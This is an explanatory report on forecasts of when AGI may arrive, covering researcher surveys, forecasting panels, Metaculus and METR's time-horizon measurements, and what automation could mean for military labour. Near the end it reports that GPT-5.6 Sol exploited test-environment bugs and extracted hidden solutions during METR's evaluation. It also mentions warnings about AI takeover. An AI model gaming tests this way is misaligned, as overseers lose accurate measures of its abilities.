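# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and what it could mean for soldiers and military power

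## What AGI, timelines, acceleration and military labour mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across most kinds of work. Existing AI systems write software, translate and sort images, but their abilities vary widely from task to task, and forecasters disagree by decades about when AI might cover the whole range. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Armed forces have reason to follow timelines because they employ many people, and a technology that replaces human work could change how many soldiers a state needs. They also depend on research and industry, which AI could speed up.

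No definition of AGI has won general acceptance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, basically met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, saying the model could not yet do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Because even OpenAI's wording leaves room for dispute, forecasters write stricter definitions of their own, and a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

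### Milestones for desk work and for all work

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) has the strictest wording for office work. It reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction). The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, and running the system may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page words the test differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after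 the system arrives.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about something broader. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 published AI researchers gave in October 2023. One group of respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated the date of "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include physical work. Before answering the second question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

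The 50% date for all occupations fell about 70 years after the date for all tasks, although the two milestones should be nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks. In the next round, in December 2024, the gap was 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Working through particular jobs first may have made respondents more cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, offers another explanation by describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That reading contradicts the survey's instructions, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have thought about adoption anyway.

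The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones, two of which matter here (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI is whether the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. TED-AI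 could therefore exist before there was enough computing power to replace most remote workers.

| Milestone | Source | What AI must do | Physical work | Limit on cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | AI Futures Project | All research on AI | No | 1% of the company's computing power for research judgement, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at top-expert level | No | Any tenth of US remote jobs on half of US AI computing power |
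| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |

Most recent forecasts concern the upper part of this table. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks how individual researchers' predictions change, found that the definition these researchers share covers only "purely cognitive labor". Requiring robotics makes a milestone harder to reach. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that because robotics lags behind, meeting the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, could be harder than building an AI that does remote jobs.

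The difference matters for soldiers because AI that does all desk work cannot by itself hold a trench, carry a stretcher or change the track on a tank. A forecast of SAR or TED-AI helps estimate when such work could be automated only if it is combined with a forecast of how quickly very capable software would lead to capable machines and the factories to build them.

### How to read a forecast

A careful timeline is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that a milestone will have arrived by each year. The median date is the year when that chance reaches 50%, and it is often not the most likely year. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. Such distributions have a long tail of later dates because a milestone can be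 delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To construct the overall curve, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's pairs and averaged the results. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The wording of the question matters at least as much. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years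 away with the second, so a shift of a few years between two surveys deserves little weight unless both used the same wording.

The probability that something happens "by" a given year includes the chance that it happens in any earlier year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. That range is the spread between individual forecasters, each of whom also sees a substantial chance that TED-AI arrives later.

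Many forecasts also depend on a condition that people often omit when quoting them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the chances are roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. The even-odds date therefore falls between those years, and quoting the forecast as "AGI by 2050" slightly overstates it. These calculations are rough because the panel's medians need not all come from the same person.

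Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, but they add another condition: "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urge companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown. An unconditional forecast must include the chance that this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also allows for a slowdown, saying that timelines become longer if laboratories or governments limit the pace.

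Respondents to the AI Impacts question on high-level machine intelligence were asked to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A war between great powers would presumably break that assumption, so the survey is a poor guide to what would happen to AI during one.

### What acceleration refers to

Claims that AI "speeds up" research can refer to uplift or to the pace of progress. Uplift is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how quickly the technology itself improves, and AI normally raises it by less than it raises productivity. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that AI as useful as making every employee work five times faster does not make research five times faster, because experiments also need computing power. If labour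 and computing power counted equally in a standard economic production function, five times the labour would raise the pace by a factor of the square root of five, about 2.2. So a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold rise in staff productivity, as Lifland and colleagues stress.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, which then make the next round of improvements faster. AI Impacts asked its respondents about a version in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. The two need not happen at the same time. The AI Futures Project expects automated hardware research and production to have longer lead times than software, and an army that wants a hundred thousand machines has to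 wait for the hardware.

### Military labour and autonomous machines

Military labour is all the human work that an armed force uses. Combat labour is the work of fighting and holding ground, done by infantry, tank crews, gunners and pilots. Support labour keeps them going through supply, repair, transport, medical care and engineering. Staff labour is the work of processing information, which includes intelligence analysis, planning, budgets and personnel records. Command labour is the work of making decisions, giving orders and taking responsibility for the result.

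Cognitive AI would affect these parts unevenly. Staff work is most like the office work in the definitions above, and a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's test should be able to do much of it. In support work, software can schedule a convoy, but a person or machine must still load the trucks. Command is largely cognitive, but a state may insist on a human commander for reasons of law or trust, even where a machine makes better decisions. The AI Impacts definitions exclude aspects of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself (their example is jury service), so "full automation of labour" could still leave some military jobs to people.

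Combat is the most physical part of military labour, and the type of machine used in it matters. An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard. If it is remotely operated, a person steers it or chooses its targets over a data link. That person is safer than a soldier at the front, but the army still has to recruit, train and pay them, and an enemy who jams the link may disable the machine. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

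Between these poles, a system may be autonomous in some functions but not others. A drone may hold its altitude or follow a route unaided while a pilot does everything else. It may steer itself through the last seconds of an attack on a target the pilot has picked, which helps when jamming is heaviest near the target. Military writers speak of a human "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" when the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene in time. The labour saving depends largely on whether one person can supervise many drones. One pilot per drone saves few people, whereas one supervisor for fifty drones could save many, though crews must still launch, recharge and repair them.

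None of this requires AGI. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is highly autonomous, but its abilities are very narrow. However, TED-AI might be able to do some battlefield work as well as desk work, because people can fly drones remotely from a screen. It would still need drones and a working communications link.

### From AGI to military power

The argument that AGI would transform military power has five steps. AGI arrives, it speeds up research, faster research yields new weapons and more production, armies then need fewer soldiers, and the balance of power between states changes. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones happen. If each had a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 17%.

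The second step is uncertain even for research on AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The obstacles at the third step are physical. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes AGI to mean systems that can do whatever a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. Such systems could design an aircraft quickly but could not assemble it or measure how it flies, so laboratories, test ranges and production lines would become the scarce resources. Lavelle still expects military innovation to accelerate greatly, and wants the United States to build that capacity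 in advance.

The fourth step, from new weapons to smaller armies, is not guaranteed. A state might keep its soldiers and add machines, particularly if its enemy does the same. A larger fleet of machines also needs more mechanics until machines can do the repairs.

Experts disagree most sharply about the fifth step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, in some versions nearly all of it, without giving any one state such a lead. The second position is coherent, because if several powers automate their armies at a similar rate, each may need fewer soldiers without any of them gaining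 on the others. CNAS adds that even a state which alone had AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and that doing so could prove unworkable.

The later steps can also happen without the first. Cheap drones with narrow software may reduce the need for soldiers long before anyone builds AGI, and AI-assisted cyberattacks could shift the balance of power between two states even if their armies stay the same size.

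## What surveys and forecasting panels say about when AGI will arrive

Most published dates for AGI come from asking people for their judgement. Such polls predate the current wave of AI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined themselves. The median respondent put the chance of it at 50% around 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075. More than a decade later, the largest survey of AI researchers gave a date of 2042, within the 2040 to 2050 range, although it used a different definition and opinions had moved a good deal in between.

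### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of these polls. It surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, and has kept its main questions almost unchanged since 2016. The newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% probability for each of the survey's two milestones.

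| Round | Respondents | Every task (high-level machine intelligence) | Every occupation (full automation of labour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task, barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier within about a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and 774 for full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues also report that the 2023 forecasts put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance on full automation of labour by 2037.

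For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, about 10%, according to Portfolio. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its names. These researchers see new models first and have a financial stake in them, so having too few of them could bias the result in either direction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found them mostly similar, but that check could not show whether people with strong views on AI were more likely to answer. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

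### Why two similar questions give such different dates

Since jobs consist of tasks, the two columns of dates should be close together. AI Impacts assigns respondents to topics at random, so it is unlikely that pessimists happened to receive the question about occupations. The wording of each question and what preceded it are more likely explanations for the gap.

Before respondents dated full automation of labour, they had to estimate when truck driving and the other sample jobs would be automated, and do the same for an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just chosen midwifery, for example, has a concrete obstacle in mind when answering the final question. Respondents who dated high-level machine intelligence did not go through these steps, and "every task" is abstract enough to bring to mind whatever AI already does well. They were also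 the only ones told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues list both differences as possible causes of the gap between the forecasts, but the instruction about disruption seems too weak to account for half a century on its own.

The 2023 survey also produced a third estimate. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years to human-level performance, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 years from the one about occupations.

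Because the answers depend so heavily on how the question is asked, most respondents probably have no settled belief about a particular year and come up with a number on the spot. The direction of change is more trustworthy because the wording stayed the same between rounds, and the forecast dates for both milestones have moved earlier in each round since 2022. A change in the sample could still have affected this trend, since the 2023 round added four conferences and journals to the original two, but Grace and colleagues found that the newcomers held similar opinions.

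Both AI Impacts questions include physical work, but the one about occupations is more relevant to an army, because a soldier's job combines tasks that one person does in one place. However, full automation of labour requires automating every occupation, including midwifery, and an army could replace its drivers decades before that. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by about the mid-2030s, and a surgeon's considerably later. Installing the wiring in a house was among the individual tasks they expected machines to be able to do last.

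Compared with the 2016 round, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers. The general shift towards earlier AGI dates is therefore weak evidence of when machines could take over physical work like a combat engineer's.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so that it can track how individuals change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and first results. Across all questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median from this panel is therefore a midpoint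 between people who disagree widely, and few of them may be confident in it.

The panel made its forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

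These dates look odd beside those from the AI Impacts survey. AI that can do desk work should arrive no later than AI that can do everything, yet the panel's date for desk work is eight years after the AI researchers' date for everything, even though the panel's date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The dates differ partly because the panel's AGI must be commercially available and acknowledged by a majority of the panellists, whereas AI Impacts asked only what would be feasible. The two groups were also made up of different people. The mismatch is another reason not to read any of these years literally.

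Asking experts what other panellists will believe has already caused one misunderstanding. In an earlier round, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the best match for reality. On average, experts expected 23% to pick the rapid scenario. The institute at first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of colleagues to pick the rapid scenario. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel.

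Most members changed their views only slightly over the panel's first nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters changed their answer by no more than one point.

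### Metaculus

Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus and revise it daily, and the site combines the forecasts into a running median. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has fairly modest requirements. One unified system must work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play, and pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

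Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is much stricter. Its Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the system must also average 90% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car. This tests physical work, though building a model on a table is far easier than repairing a vehicle in the field.

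| When the forecast stood | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Unlike the researchers' dates, the Metaculus medians moved later through 2025. The median forecast for a weakly general system has stayed about two years away, at 24 months in December 2024 and 25 months in July 2026. The median for the stricter definition moved three years later between February and October 2025, then moved slightly earlier by March 2026, when the Longterm Wiki saved a copy. Opinion remains very spread out. In August 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast for general AI ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

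Part of the early optimism may have been temporary. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) connects the short forecasts of early 2025 with excitement over o1 and o3, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The rules of the forecasting questions could also have made the predicted dates later. AI companies have little reason to have one system both play a 1980s video game under the stated conditions and build a toy car, so a forecaster may expect the abilities to exist well before anyone demonstrates them together. If so, the median dates partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

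### How past forecasts have turned out

No one can yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but the same people have made many shorter-term predictions that can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

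Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members. On FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI systems had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames two mistakes. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fall back towards the older trend, and he had thought about scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

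The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have not formally validated the solution, and doing so could take years. But Todd points to hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

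The institute's own records support his view of the direction of the error. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on a later round, concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

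In the spring 2026 round, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts for December were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to both medians.

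Not every group underestimated the pace of AI progress. Another survey collected predictions about 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written jointly with the organisers, explains that the survey was meant to track whether events were heading towards a scenario like *AI 2027*. It may have helped that the ​forecasters were looking only a year ahead and that, as volunteers for such an exercise, they probably followed AI closely.

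Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the outcome favours his side of the debate. He does include his failures. But most of his examples are benchmarks, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about benchmarks without being wrong about AGI. Benchmarks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which also makes them convenient to train on. An employee has to find out what the client wants, deal with colleagues, remember last month's decisions and notice when a plan is failing. A score of 94% in mathematics is weak evidence that an AI can do these things.

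The economic record partly supports this reply. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and colleagues separately surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth up to 2030. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's newsletter, respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and even with rapid progress only AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

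Revenue is stronger evidence of AI's usefulness than a test score, because customers pay for AI that they at least expect to use. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn at an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The panel also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. AI's useful work has therefore grown faster than forecasters expected, but they underestimated it by much less than they underestimated scores in mathematics. None of these tests involves lifting, driving or repairing anything, so the panellists' errors are a good reason to expect AI to do software engineers' work sooner, but only weak evidence that it will do the work of infantry sooner.

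### Company leaders and sceptics

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates than the panels. According to ABC Money, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AGI by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it is probably three to five years away. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in October of that year he promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. ABC Money groups the AGI dates under one loose definition, although the speakers do not all mean the same thing by the term. Murphy and colleagues observe that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of what such leaders warn about.

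Investors publish similar predictions. Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, ended his *State of AI Report* of October 2026 with the forecast "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in a Korean analysis, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know in a year's time whether the forecast came true. Benaich does grade his other predictions. He counted two of the ten he made the year before as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

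Executives and investors have reasons to name early dates, because a company that seems close to AGI can more easily raise money, hire researchers and get governments' attention. Sincere belief also leads to early dates, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to found or join such a company. Executives see models months before release, which gives them information outsiders lack and may be why they did comparatively well in Todd's scoring.

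AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, gives them a far worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the ledger but a small error for Todd. Five cases are also too few to establish a rate, and selecting the most prominent claims skews the sample toward reckless ones.

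Among the sceptics, Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has the most fundamental objection. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns mainly from text does not come to understand how the physical world behaves. If he is right, progress on benchmarks could continue for years without producing a machine that can work in a muddy field. LeCun now has a company developing an alternative, so his interest in the argument is commercial as well as scientific.

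Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks cannot reason reliably without additional machinery, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. His reputation depends on that position, much as Altman's depends on the opposite one. The past year has weakened his position on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in the field that has since occurred, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, is a milder sceptic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away because AI agents still lacked abilities that an employee needs, such as learning continuously on the job. Even that estimate is well over a decade earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median.

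Doubting that AGI is near can also be politically useful. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan declared that predictions of doom and of imminent AGI had proved wrong, Lovely recounts in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a translated MIT Technology Review article. Both came to government from technology investing and opposed strict regulation, which is easier to resist if AGI is distant. Even at the time, the reception of one product was weak evidence for their claim.

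Ordinary researchers, who have less at stake, are divided. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. But 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure current methods were enough. The sample is small and the definition is much easier to satisfy than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the poll cannot show that researchers have shortened their timelines since AI Impacts surveyed them.

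Stronger claims followed on 5 November 2026, when METR reported that AI had roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gathered the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, within a year. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe or the overthrow of a government within six months. By 19 November the story had reached officials and soldiers through Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), an article in the American government and defence press.

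Mother Jones describes Christiano's warning as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. The group is small and closely connected (Cotra and Christiano are married), so its members' statements are not independent evidence. Nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk also attract more money and attention when the risk seems close. But the AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute surveys and the Metaculus medians in the table all predate METR's report, so they do not reflect it. METR studied software research at a single company, however, so its findings provide little direct evidence about when AI will be able to do physical work.

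## What trend lines and timeline models predict

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do today and extend the trend, instead of asking people to name a year. The trend line that forecasters use most comes from METR, a research group. It tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If recent rates continue, AI systems would be able to complete month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project builds more elaborate models that include AI's effect on AI research, and its forecast dates have moved by years in both directions since 2025.

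### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as they work on tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average and work as fast as they can from the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, though METR has only an estimate for some tasks.

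*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first collection of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR enlarged the collection in January 2026. The new version has 228 tasks, 66 of which take less than a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

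An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

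The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these figures imply that the model's odds of success halve each time task length doubles, so it should succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks but only 29% of 40-hour tasks. The ratio between the two horizons varies by model. Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was more than ten, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

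A 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for 16 hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and METR found that among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

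### Extending the line

Between 2019 and early 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, so it slightly more than tripled each year. Newer models improved faster. METR's results file, as quoted on Poleg's website, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period but about 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply as it approaches a fixed date.

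The measurements have become much less certain as the horizons have grown. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Shorter estimates can be uncertain too. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

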